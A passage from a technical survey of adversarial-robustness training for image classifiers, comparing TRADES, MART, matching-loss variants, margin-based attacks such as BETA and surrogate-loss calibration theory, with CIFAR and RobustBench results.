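Zhang and colleagues released their trained networks and invited others to attack them. On the CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 56.61% to 53.08%, and the best attack submitted since, in December 2020, lowered it to 52.92%. The network's boundary error is therefore at least 32%, higher than the 28.49% measured with PGD. This drop in accuracy is small compared with the collapse of the released ALP model.

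TRADES also kept its advantage over adversarial training under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, about nine points lower than TRADES, and the gap under PGD was similar. (The TRADES network was trained and tested at ε = 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.) TRADES has a smaller lead in more recent comparisons. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses both methods to train the same ResNet-18. Under the most damaging of six attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 46.98% for TRADES and 44.28% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 23.05% and 21.26%. Some of the original nine points may therefore have come from other details of training, though the networks also differ in size.

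In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 model has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) trained it with the TRADES loss at β = 5. The training followed the recipe of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which reached 70.69% under AutoAttack with the same β.

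The loss has hardly changed since 2019, so it accounts for little of the 20-point rise. The 2023 model learned from 50 million synthetic images and the 2024 model from 300 million, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Both networks are also much larger than the original. More data may also change the best pairing weight. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) found that, with large networks and generated images, lowering β to 3 or 4 improved clean accuracy and left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged.

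*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that a loss with a stronger theoretical guarantee outperformed TRADES in direct comparisons. It improved robust accuracy by 1.12 points and clean accuracy by 2.54 points on CIFAR-100, and by 0.29 and 0.95 points, respectively, on SVHN.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much data and computation go into training. In a small study, people also classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The perturbation had changed most of the remaining images so much that they no longer looked like their original class. A matching loss wrongly penalizes a model for changing its prediction on such images.

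### Identical runs with different random seeds

TRADES can also produce gradient masking, and whether it does may depend on chance. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the initial weights and the order of the images. They used β = 3, a batch size of 256, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and the KL form of the loss. They measured accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD after each of 200 epochs, then tested the network from the best epoch with AutoAttack.

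One ordinary run had 24.4% accuracy under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. A run with another seed had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack caused most of that difference. Alone, it reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, well below the 19.2% under AutoAttack's version of PGD on cross-entropy, which is a strong sign of masking. Choosing the network by its PGD accuracy made the problem worse because it favoured epochs in which masking had inflated that accuracy.

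Li and colleagues then counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten at each setting, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The random seed mattered mainly in the middle of this range, since most other settings gave the same outcome every time. At β = 3 with a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem in all ten runs. At β = 1, all three runs that reduced the rate during training were still unstable, and their accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

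The number of classes also mattered. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs with a batch size of 256 was unstable, and it used β = 1. The original CIFAR-10 results used β = 6 and held up under AutoAttack, so this finding does not undermine them. It is a greater concern for studies that use TRADES as a baseline with a low β and many classes, and test only with PGD.

Surprisingly, a low β makes masking more likely even though it gives the matching term less weight. Li and colleagues do not explain why.

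#### The proposed cause

Li and colleagues tracked how well the attack had converged to see when masking began. They used the first-order stationary condition, which estimates from the gradient how much further the loss could rise within the allowed region and is near zero when the attack has reached a maximum. In one unstable run it rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD hardly moved. Around the same time, the network's training accuracy on adversarial images came close to its accuracy on clean ones, and in some epochs exceeded it because the perturbations were helping the network classify the images. Teymourian and colleagues describe the same symptom in adversarial training with single-step attacks, where accuracy against the training attack can exceed clean accuracy while accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero.

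Li and colleagues think this happens because the attack in TRADES increases the distance between the clean and adversarial predictions, while the weight update reduces it. The update can reduce it by making the network robust, or by distorting the loss surface so that this particular attack no longer finds large differences. In the batches where the problem began, the gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady, which is consistent with this explanation.

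They also replaced the attack during training with ordinary PGD against the true label and kept the KL term in the weight update. The masking almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell by about three points:

| Runs | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Unstable | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| PGD against the label in training | 50.3% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
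| Unstable seeds, with noise added | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

This is good evidence that the disagreement attack contributes to gradient masking in TRADES. The attack can't be the only cause of masking in matching losses, because ALP's attacks used class labels and the version with a clean classification loss still had masked gradients on Tiny ImageNet.

#### The remedy

Some unstable runs recovered on their own. In one, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142 and the convergence measure fell back to almost zero. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the distorted region.

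They imitate this in their remedy. They check the convergence measure after every epoch. If it is above a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, and they never select a network from an epoch that failed the check. This adds little computation because they already compute the attacks for validation. With the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, the level of the regular runs.

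Adversarial weight perturbation, a more general technique, did not prevent the instability. It trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs, which usually flattens the loss surface. When Li and colleagues added it to TRADES, all ten runs at β = 3 were unstable, compared with seven without it. They suspect that it flattens the surface overall but leaves small rugged areas around the images, and that these are enough to stop PGD.

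## Which distance to use and which prediction should move

ALP compares logits and TRADES compares probabilities, but in both methods the clean and adversarial predictions come from the same network. Training can therefore make them match more closely by improving the adversarial prediction or by worsening the clean one. Researchers have since tried other distances, stopped the matching term from moving the clean prediction, and given misclassified images more weight. Under AutoAttack, these changes usually improved clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

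### Gradients of four distances

As before, z and z′ are the clean and adversarial logits, and p and q are the corresponding probabilities. The table gives each distance and its gradient with respect to the logit of class j.

| Distance | Formula | Gradient, adversarial logit | Gradient, clean logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, on logits | Σ (z_k − z′_k)² | 2(z′_j − z_j) | 2(z_j − z′_j) |
| KL(p ‖ q), as in TRADES | Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k) | q_j − p_j | p_j [ln(p_j / q_j) − KL(p ‖ q)] |
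| KL(q ‖ p) | Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k) | q_j [ln(q_j / p_j) − KL(q ‖ p)] | p_j − q_j |
| Squared, on probabilities | Σ (p_k − q_k)² | 2q_j [q_j − p_j − A] | 2p_j [p_j − q_j − B] |

Here A is Σ q_k(q_k − p_k) and B is Σ p_k(p_k − q_k). The next table applies the formulas to the flipped pair from earlier sections, which has clean logits (3, 1, 0) and adversarial logits (1.9, 2.1, 0). The first class is the true class, and the gradients are with respect to its logit.

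| Distance | Value | Gradient, adversarial | Gradient, clean | Value, all logits × 0.1 | Value, all logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, on logits | 2.42 | −2.20 | +2.20 | 0.0242 | 242 |
| KL(p ‖ q) | 0.396 | −0.422 | +0.251 | 0.0043 | 2.13 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 0.509 | −0.507 | +0.422 | 0.0043 | 17.3 |
| Squared, on probabilities | 0.339 | −0.381 | +0.190 | 0.0030 | 1.55 |

As in the ALP example, minimizing any of the four distances raises the true class's score on the adversarial copy (negative gradient) and lowers it on the clean image (positive gradient). With the squared logit distance, the two gradients are equal in size. The gradient on the clean logit is about 60% as large as on the adversarial one with KL(p ‖ q), and half as large with the squared probability distance.

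Adding the same number to every adversarial logit changes the squared logit distance but not the other three distances, and even the squared logit distance stays the same if the number is also added to every clean logit.

Shrinking all the logits lowers every distance in the table, so none of the four removes that loophole. They differ more when the logits grow. The squared logit distance and the two KL divergences have no upper limit, while the squared probability distance cannot exceed 2. This limit keeps one badly mismatched image from dominating a batch, but that distance's gradient can also vanish where the network most needs correcting. With clean logits of (10, 0) and adversarial logits of (0, 10), the gradient for the first adversarial logit is −0.0002 under the squared probability distance and −1.0 under KL(p ‖ q).

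### How matching can spoil the clean prediction

With a pairing weight of 6, the TRADES loss for the flipped pair is the clean cross-entropy of 0.17 plus 6 × 0.396, or 2.55. Moving the adversarial logits to (3, 1, 0) would make both predictions correct and reduce the loss to 0.17. If the clean logits moved to (1.9, 2.1, 0) instead, both predictions would be wrong, but the loss would still fall by about two thirds, to 0.86. Training may therefore move towards this worse outcome when the adversarial prediction is hard to correct.

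Only cross-entropy resists this drift. Its gradient for the true class's clean logit is −0.16, while the weighted matching term contributes +1.51. (In a real network, one weight update moves both sets of logits, so these figures give the direction of each pull and not the final movement.)

KL(p ‖ q) moves a confident clean prediction less than the squared logit distance does. For the (10, 0) and (0, 10) pair, the gradient with respect to the first clean logit is 0.0009 for KL(p ‖ q) and 20 for the squared logit distance. Among clean predictions, TRADES therefore mainly moves the less confident ones.

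### Splitting KL into two parts

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, explain this behaviour by splitting KL(p ‖ q) into two losses that together have the same gradients:

¼ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k [(z_j − z_k) − (z′_j − z′_k)]² − Σ_k p_k ln q_k

The left-hand part is a weighted squared error. For every pair of classes, it compares the gap between their logits on the clean image with the same gap on the adversarial copy. It holds the weights p_j p_k and the adversarial logits fixed, so it moves only the clean logits. The right-hand part is cross-entropy with a soft label, meaning the target is the whole clean prediction rather than a single correct class. It holds that target fixed and moves only the adversarial logits.

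In the flipped pair, the gap between the first two classes is 2 on the clean image and −0.2 on the adversarial copy, a difference of 2.2. This difference is weighted by the product of the two classes' clean probabilities, 0.844 × 0.114 = 0.096, so it adds 0.212 to the gradient for the first clean logit. The first and third classes add another 0.039, which gives the 0.251 in the table. If one class has nearly all the probability, every weight is close to zero and the clean logits hardly move.

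Cui and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this arrangement. First, the squared-error part has no effect if a method holds the clean prediction fixed, so they let that part move the adversarial logits as well. Second, the weights come from the network's prediction for each image, so they emphasise the wrong class when the network misclassifies the image. They replaced these with weights from the average prediction for all training images of the true class, which requires labels.

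They tested each change on CIFAR-100, starting from a version of TRADES that adds adversarial weight perturbation and increases ε gradually during training:

| Matching loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| The two-part form, unchanged | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error also moves the adversarial logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| The same, with class-average weights | 65.76% | 31.91% |

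The top two losses have identical gradients, so the differences between them, 0.33 and 0.09 points, give a rough idea of the noise. Letting the squared error move both sets of logits made little difference. Almost all of the improvement came from the class-average weights, which added 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.5 points of robust accuracy.

Further tests in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that class information does not fully explain the gain. Cui and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature before averaging the predictions, which makes the weights more even. At a temperature of 4, the network reached the clean accuracy of 65.76% and AutoAttack accuracy of 31.91% given above. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, clean accuracy was 59.99%, almost three points below the KL baseline, although accuracy under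 AutoAttack was still 31.35%. The gain in clean accuracy therefore depends on evening out the weights.

The coefficient of the squared-error term also affects the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 67.52% to 65.76% and raised robust accuracy from 31.29% to 31.91%. Raising it further to 6 lowered both.

### Conflicting gradients

Another approach is to stop the matching term from moving the clean prediction at all. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, argue that this movement interferes with classification. Most of their experiments match a network's internal activations, which they call representations, instead of its logits. Their basic loss applies cross-entropy to both the clean and adversarial images and adds a cosine distance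 between the two representations.

The interference was measured by comparing the directions of the classification loss and matching loss gradients, taken with respect to the network's weights, throughout training. A cosine similarity of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and a negative value means a step that lowers one loss tends to raise the other. With the basic loss, the similarity stayed near zero and the gradients opposed each other in more than 40% of the parameters.

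These figures alone are weak evidence of conflict, because two unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near zero and disagree in about half of the parameters. In a second, more convincing experiment, Waseda and colleagues split the matching loss into a part that moves only the adversarial representation and a part that moves only the clean one, then trained with each separately. The part that moves the clean representation conflicted strongly with classification, while using only the part that moves the adversarial representation largely removed the conflict.

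Their explanation uses a single linear layer, whose output on an adversarial input is the clean output plus Wᵀδ, where W holds the weights and δ is the perturbation. Moving the adversarial output towards the clean one reduces that term, whereas moving the clean output towards the adversarial one trains the network to reproduce the effect of a perturbation that the clean image doesn't contain.

The remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the clean output as a constant when computing the gradient of the matching term. Virtual adversarial training already did this in 2015. For KL(p ‖ q), the stop-gradient removes the squared-error part of the decoupled loss, the part Cui and colleagues wanted to strengthen.

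#### Stopping the gradient was not enough

The stop-gradient reduced the conflict but did not reliably improve the networks. Waseda and colleagues also had to give clean and adversarial images separate batch normalisation during training. Batch normalisation is a standard layer that rescales activations using their average and spread within a batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different activations, so shared statistics suit neither group well. The table shows ResNet-18's clean accuracy followed by its accuracy under AutoAttack.

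| Training | Gradient similarity, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic matching loss | 0.06 | 82.93% / 46.50% | 60.23% / 19.66% |
| Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 82.47% / 45.21% | 61.55% / 20.15% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.14 | 84.35% / 47.96% | 62.41% / 22.45% |
| Both | 0.59 | 85.51% / 49.30% | 67.04% / 22.25% |

On CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient alone raised the similarity more than any other change, but clean and robust accuracy both fell. Waseda and colleagues found that it let the clean and adversarial representations move further apart, which made shared normalisation work less well. With separate normalisation, the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 points on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy rose by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100.

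The choice of normalisation statistics also greatly affects accuracy at test time. The full method normally uses statistics from adversarial images, and with these one network was 87.93% accurate on clean images and 52.13% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. Switching the same network to statistics from clean images raised its clean accuracy to 92.84% but reduced its accuracy under PGD to 1.98%.

#### The same change in TRADES

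Waseda and colleagues also adapted TRADES and tested it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 48.54% to 48.58%. Besides the stop-gradient and separate normalisation, this version adds cross-entropy on adversarial images and reverses the direction of the KL divergence, so the comparison with ordinary TRADES does not isolate the effect of any one of the four changes.

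Removing one component at a time is more informative. Without the stop-gradient, the adapted version had 82.13% clean and 48.97% robust accuracy, so the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by about 3.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. Without separate normalisation, the figures were 80.90% and 49.93%. Both components therefore improved this version's clean accuracy and slightly reduced its robust accuracy.

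In their measurements, close agreement between clean and adversarial representations did not ensure high accuracy. The basic matching loss produced an average cosine similarity of 0.9985, the highest of all the methods they compared. The full method averaged only 0.9450 but was more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

#### Using a separate network as the target

A separate guide network can also protect the clean prediction. In LBGAT (2021), the guide learns from clean images and labels, and a squared-distance loss pulls the main network's adversarial output towards the guide's clean output. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, LBGAT reached 85.50% clean accuracy and 49.26% under AutoAttack, close to the adapted version of TRADES. Waseda and colleagues attribute its success to the same two causes, since separate networks share neither weights nor normalisation statistics.

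Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *D2R*, add a KL divergence to LBGAT's squared distance. On CIFAR-10, the combination was more robust to 20-step PGD than the squared distance alone. They also found that a guide trained alongside the main network worked better than a pre-trained one with the same architecture.

The full loss used by Liu and colleagues also has a term for clean images, the absolute difference between the KL divergences in the two directions. This is an odd measure of agreement because it can be zero when the networks favour opposite classes. For example, if the guide predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the main network predicts (0.1, 0.9), both divergences are 1.76. They report that the term improved robustness, but any benefit must come from something other than agreement in general.

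### MART: more weight on mistakes

Wang and colleagues designed MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) after further tests on the 13% of training images that their first network had misclassified. Leaving those images unperturbed in a new training run drastically reduced robustness, while leaving the same number of correctly classified images unperturbed had only a slight effect. Weakening the attack on the misclassified images from ten steps of PGD to a single gradient step made little difference.

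They start from a count of errors. Every image counts once if its adversarial copy is misclassified, and once more if the clean prediction is wrong and the attack changes it. The second count would add nothing for correctly classified images, where disagreement and error coincide. Wang and colleagues then replace each indicator with something differentiable:

−ln q_y − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of q_k) + λ · KL(p ‖ q) · (1 − p_y)

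The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the adversarial copy. The second penalises a high probability for the most likely wrong class, which encourages a larger margin. In the matching term, 1 − p_y replaces the 0-1 indicator of whether the clean prediction is wrong. It is 0.16 for the flipped pair, whose clean prediction is right, and would be 0.98 for an image whose true class had a probability of 0.02. The attack is PGD on cross-entropy, as in ordinary adversarial training.

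This weight can also reverse the direction in which the matching term moves the clean prediction. Training can lower the term by reducing either the KL divergence or the weight, and the weight falls as the true class's clean probability rises. For the flipped pair, the KL divergence contributes +0.039 to the gradient for the true class's clean logit and the weight contributes −0.052. The total is −0.013, so gradient descent slightly raises that logit, whereas the unweighted term would lower it. MART has no separate cross-entropy on clean images, so this effect may help preserve clean accuracy.

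Waseda and colleagues retrained MART with its official code and default settings. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack. Imagenette is a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

| Network and dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.77% / 42.42% | 81.25% / 48.54% | 82.15% / 47.83% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.82% / 19.50% | 54.74% / 23.60% | 54.54% / 26.04% |
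| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.06% / 46.26% | 84.33% / 51.75% | 86.10% / 49.11% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 59.83% / 23.94% | 57.61% / 26.88% | 57.75% / 24.89% |
| Imagenette | 84.58% / 52.25% | 79.21% / 53.98% | 84.07% / 59.89% |

MART was more robust than adversarial training in all five comparisons but more robust than TRADES in only two. On CIFAR-100, it was 2.4 points more robust than TRADES with the smaller network and 2.0 points less robust with the larger one. The comparisons are therefore fairly good evidence that MART improves on adversarial training, but not that it improves on TRADES.

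### Replacing KL with a squared error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* questions whether clean and adversarial predictions should match exactly. Suppose people would call an image a cat 80% of the time and a perturbed copy a cat 70% of the time. A perfect model would predict 80% for the first and 70% for the second, but the usual surrogate for robust error would penalise it for the difference. The paper instead defines a self-consistent robust error, which compares the prediction for each perturbed image with the true class probabilities for that image.

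Nobody knows those true probabilities. But if the measure of distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the usual training objective still limits the self-consistent error:

|usual objective − C| ≤ self-consistent error ≤ usual objective + C

C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the allowed region around each image, and it depends on the data, not the model. The right-hand inequality means lowering the usual objective helps at first. The left-hand inequality means pushing the objective far below C must eventually increase the self-consistent error, because the model becomes smoother than the data. In a one-dimensional example with C at about 0.12, the self-consistent error began to rise once the objective fell to about that level.

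KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the paper tested true distance metrics in its place. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at the best of three learning rates, accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 47.8% with the sum of absolute differences and 52.7% with the Euclidean distance, both below the 53.0% with KL. Squaring the Euclidean distance raised accuracy to 54.6%. The squared distance is not a metric, but a second theorem extends the bound to increasing convex functions of a metric, which include its square.

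The paper then tested the squared error on probabilities under AutoAttack, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaging five runs:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training, squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES, KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

In TRADES, the change added 2.0 points of clean accuracy. It also added 0.3 points under AutoAttack, but that is no larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was up to 0.35 points. Capping the loss for each image raised both slightly more, to 83.75% clean accuracy and 49.57% under AutoAttack. The higher clean accuracy fits the gradients in the worked example, where the squared probability distance had the weakest pull on the clean logit. However, the paper's theory also replaces the classification loss with the new distance,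 so the matching term may not account for the whole improvement.

The pattern was similar with a million generated training images. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet trained with KL reached 59.18% clean accuracy and 30.81% accuracy under AutoAttack. One trained with squared error and a pairing weight of 4 reached 62.08% and 31.40% in half as many epochs. The two runs also used different batch sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

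### Rankings on RobustBench

Cui and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled test of a new matching loss on a competitive training recipe. They kept the TRADES-based recipe of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced only the KL divergence, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Dataset and generated images | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 million | KL | 92.44% | 67.31% |
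| CIFAR-10, 20 million | Modified KL | 92.16% | 67.75% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 million | KL | 72.58% | 38.83% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 million | Modified KL | 73.65% | 39.37% |

With generated images, the modified loss added about half a point of robust accuracy on each dataset, a third of what it added on CIFAR-100 without them. There seems to be less for a better loss to correct when there is more training data.

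Cui and colleagues reported a new state of the art on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, that can be true only among networks of similar size. Changing the loss improved the original recipe by 0.4 points, but a larger network and more generated images had already improved it by 3.4.

The CIFAR-10 leader as of April 2026 still uses the TRADES loss. Under AutoAttack, the modified KL network is six points behind it, and the best squared-error network from 2022 is ten points behind, at 63.74%. Both were trained on far fewer generated images than the leader, so these gaps don't show that their losses are worse.

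## Whether optimising the surrogate optimises the error

In adversarial training, the attacker raises a surrogate loss to find a damaging perturbation, and the weight update lowers it. Neither step necessarily moves the 0-1 loss in the same direction. A perturbation can maximise cross-entropy without causing an error, and a classifier's average surrogate loss can be arbitrarily close to the minimum while an attacker can still fool it on every input. Changing the attacker's objective solves the first problem. The second is harder, and the usual convex losses avoid it only on some data distributions.

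### How raising a surrogate can miss an error

An upper bound on the 0-1 loss helps the defender but not the attacker. Robey and colleagues point out that the bound can grow without limit while the 0-1 loss stays at zero. In their ten-class example from earlier, the harmless perturbation had a cross-entropy of 2.21, against 0.71 for the one that caused a misclassification.

The range of cross-entropy values that allows such mistakes widens with the number of classes, K. If an example's cross-entropy is below ln 2, or 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability and the prediction is right. If it is above ln K, the prediction must be wrong, which is why Mosbach and colleagues marked 2.30 on their ten-class plots. Between these limits, the prediction can be right or wrong. The limits coincide for two classes, but the range between them runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from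 0.69 to 6.91 for ImageNet's thousand.

Robey and colleagues also analyse a three-class linear classifier whose logits for an input (x₁, x₂) are (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The clean input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and has logits (1, 0, 0). An attacker may move the input by up to 0.8 in any direction. Robey and colleagues compare an attacker who maximises cross-entropy with one who maximises a wrong class's lead over the true class. The two middle rows of the table extend their example to attackers who maximise a matching distance from the clean output.

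| The attacker maximises | Perturbation | New logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | 0.2 | No |
| Squared logit distance | (0.8, 0) | (1, −0.8, 0.8) | 0.69 | 0.2 | No |
| KL divergence | (0.75, 0.28) | (0.72, −0.75, 0.75) | 0.82 | −0.03 | Yes |
| A wrong class's lead | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | −0.13 | Yes |

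Cross-entropy rises most when the true class loses probability equally to both wrong classes, but then neither wrong class becomes more probable than the true class. The squared distance rises most when the two wrong logits move apart and the true logit does not change.

Maximising KL divergence works here, but it can fail even with two classes. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.6, 0.4), the first class is correct, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. One changes the prediction to (0.95, 0.05), which is more confident in the correct class, with a KL divergence of 0.56. The other changes it to (0.45, 0.55), which is an error, with a KL divergence of 0.05. An attacker who maximises KL divergence chooses the first and misses the error. Maximising cross-entropy against the true label would have selected the second.

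For output matching, the choice of attack affects what a small distance can guarantee. In the linear example, the perturbation found with cross-entropy has a squared logit distance of 0.64 from the clean output, but the perturbation in the bottom row, which causes an error, has a distance of 0.96. Training on pairs chosen this way, as ALP does, could therefore use a smaller distance than that of the perturbation that causes the error. An attacker who maximises the squared distance itself finds a perturbation with a distance of 1.28. This perturbation causes no error either, but no allowed perturbation has a larger distance, so the margin-based bound on changes of class still holds. KL divergence gives no such bound, since it can be almost zero when the class changes.

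### Attacking the margin directly

The remedy of Robey and colleagues is to give the attacker and the defender different objectives. The defender still minimises an upper bound such as cross-entropy. The attacker looks for the wrong class j and the perturbation δ that

maximise z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ), over all j ≠ y and all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This quantity is the margin with its sign reversed. If its maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if the maximum is negative, no allowed perturbation does. Solving this problem therefore solves the original 0-1 attack exactly, and the objective has a useful gradient. In the ten-class example, the reversed margin is −0.095 for the harmless perturbation and 0.040 for the one that causes an error, so the attacker now picks the latter.

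The equivalence assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum. On a neural network, gradient steps can get stuck on this objective just as they do on cross-entropy, so a failed attack still doesn't prove that the network is robust.

Robey and colleagues' best targeted attack (BETA) runs a separate projected gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest reversed margin. They tested it with 30 steps and one start on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The top model kept 70.78% accuracy under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. Across all nine models, the gap between the two attacks was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and BETA ran about five times as fast.

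AutoAttack was slightly stronger on every model, and its targeted component, when restricted to 30 steps, was either slightly stronger or equal. That component already uses a margin-based loss and targets each wrong class in turn. The theory is therefore better seen as an explanation of why an existing attack works than as the source of a stronger one.

### Training against the margin attack

The same attack can supply the perturbed images for adversarial training. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 by minimising cross-entropy on the images that BETA found. For each run, they compared the network with the best validation result to the one from the final epoch. The table's attack columns give accuracy for the best network, then the last. "Adaptive PGD" is the PGD variant from AutoAttack that sets its own step size.

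| Training | Clean (best) | PGD, 40 steps | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.71% | 45.91% → 39.45% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 47.76% → 42.92% | 43.34% → 41.33% |
| MART | 78.80% | 48.41% → 41.55% | 45.00% → 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% → 45.00% | 44.32% → 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% → 48.70% | 45.27% → 45.25% |

Ordinary adversarial training and BETA training differ mainly in the networks at the end of training. Ordinary adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then declines. Against a 40-step PGD attack, its accuracy fell 6.5 points from the peak, while that of ten-step BETA training fell 0.2.

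Among the best networks, the advantage mostly disappears. With ten steps each, BETA and adversarial training do equally well under adaptive PGD. BETA's 20-step version leads, but the other methods trained with only ten steps, and BETA also repeats each step for nine wrong classes. Oddly, the last adversarially trained network was more accurate under adaptive PGD than under ordinary PGD, although the adaptive attack is usually stronger.

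Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of an improper surrogate. Their results fit that explanation but show only that the overfitting went away when the attack changed.

### What a low surrogate loss still guarantees

If the attack finds the true maximum of the loss, the average worst-case cross-entropy in base 2 is an upper limit on robust error. Cross-entropy is at least 1 at any perturbation that causes an error, so the maximum for that image is also at least 1, even if a harmless perturbation attains it. Surrogate-based training keeps this guarantee under that condition, although Robey and colleagues write that the usual form of such training "voids all guarantees" of robustness.

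This helps only if the loss can get that low. An attacker can fool the leading CIFAR-10 classifier on at least 26% of test images, so its average worst-case loss on the test set is at least 0.26. When some loss is unavoidable, we instead need a guarantee that getting close to the lowest possible loss also gets close to the lowest possible error.

### Calibration and consistency

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) defines two versions of this guarantee for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign, counting zero as +1. The surrogate is a margin loss φ, and its adversarial version is the largest value of φ(y·f(x′)) over all allowed x′. R_φ(f) is the average of this worst-case loss, R_rob(f) is the robust error, and R*_φ and R*_rob are the lowest values of each that any classifier can reach.

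Consistency concerns the whole distribution. The loss φ is adversarially consistent if, for every distribution and every sequence of classifiers f₁, f₂, …,

R_φ(f_n) → R*_φ implies R_rob(f_n) → R*_rob

Calibration concerns one input at a time. Let η be the probability that the label at x is +1. The expected surrogate loss there is

C_φ(f, x, η) = η · max φ(f(x′)) + (1 − η) · max φ(−f(x′))

and C_01 is the same expression with the 0-1 loss in place of φ. The loss is calibrated if, for every x, every η and every tolerance ξ > 0, there is some τ > 0 such that any classifier whose C_φ is within τ of its minimum has a C_01 within ξ of its minimum. If one τ works for all x and η, the loss is uniformly calibrated.

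Without an attacker, the two properties are equivalent for continuous margin losses, provided the classifier can be any function. Training can then choose the score at each input separately, so the best classifier overall is the one that is best at every input. A convex loss that is differentiable at zero is calibrated exactly when its slope there is negative. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition.

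Calibration and consistency are no longer equivalent when an attacker can perturb the input, because the worst-case loss at x depends on the scores at every point within ε, and those scores also determine the loss at neighbouring inputs that may have different labels. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but it may no longer be sufficient.

### Convex losses and linear models

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, began with linear classifiers, whose score is f(x) = θ·x with a weight vector θ of length 1. A perturbation of length ε can change the score by at most ε, so the classifier gets an input right under every such perturbation only if y·f(x) is greater than ε.

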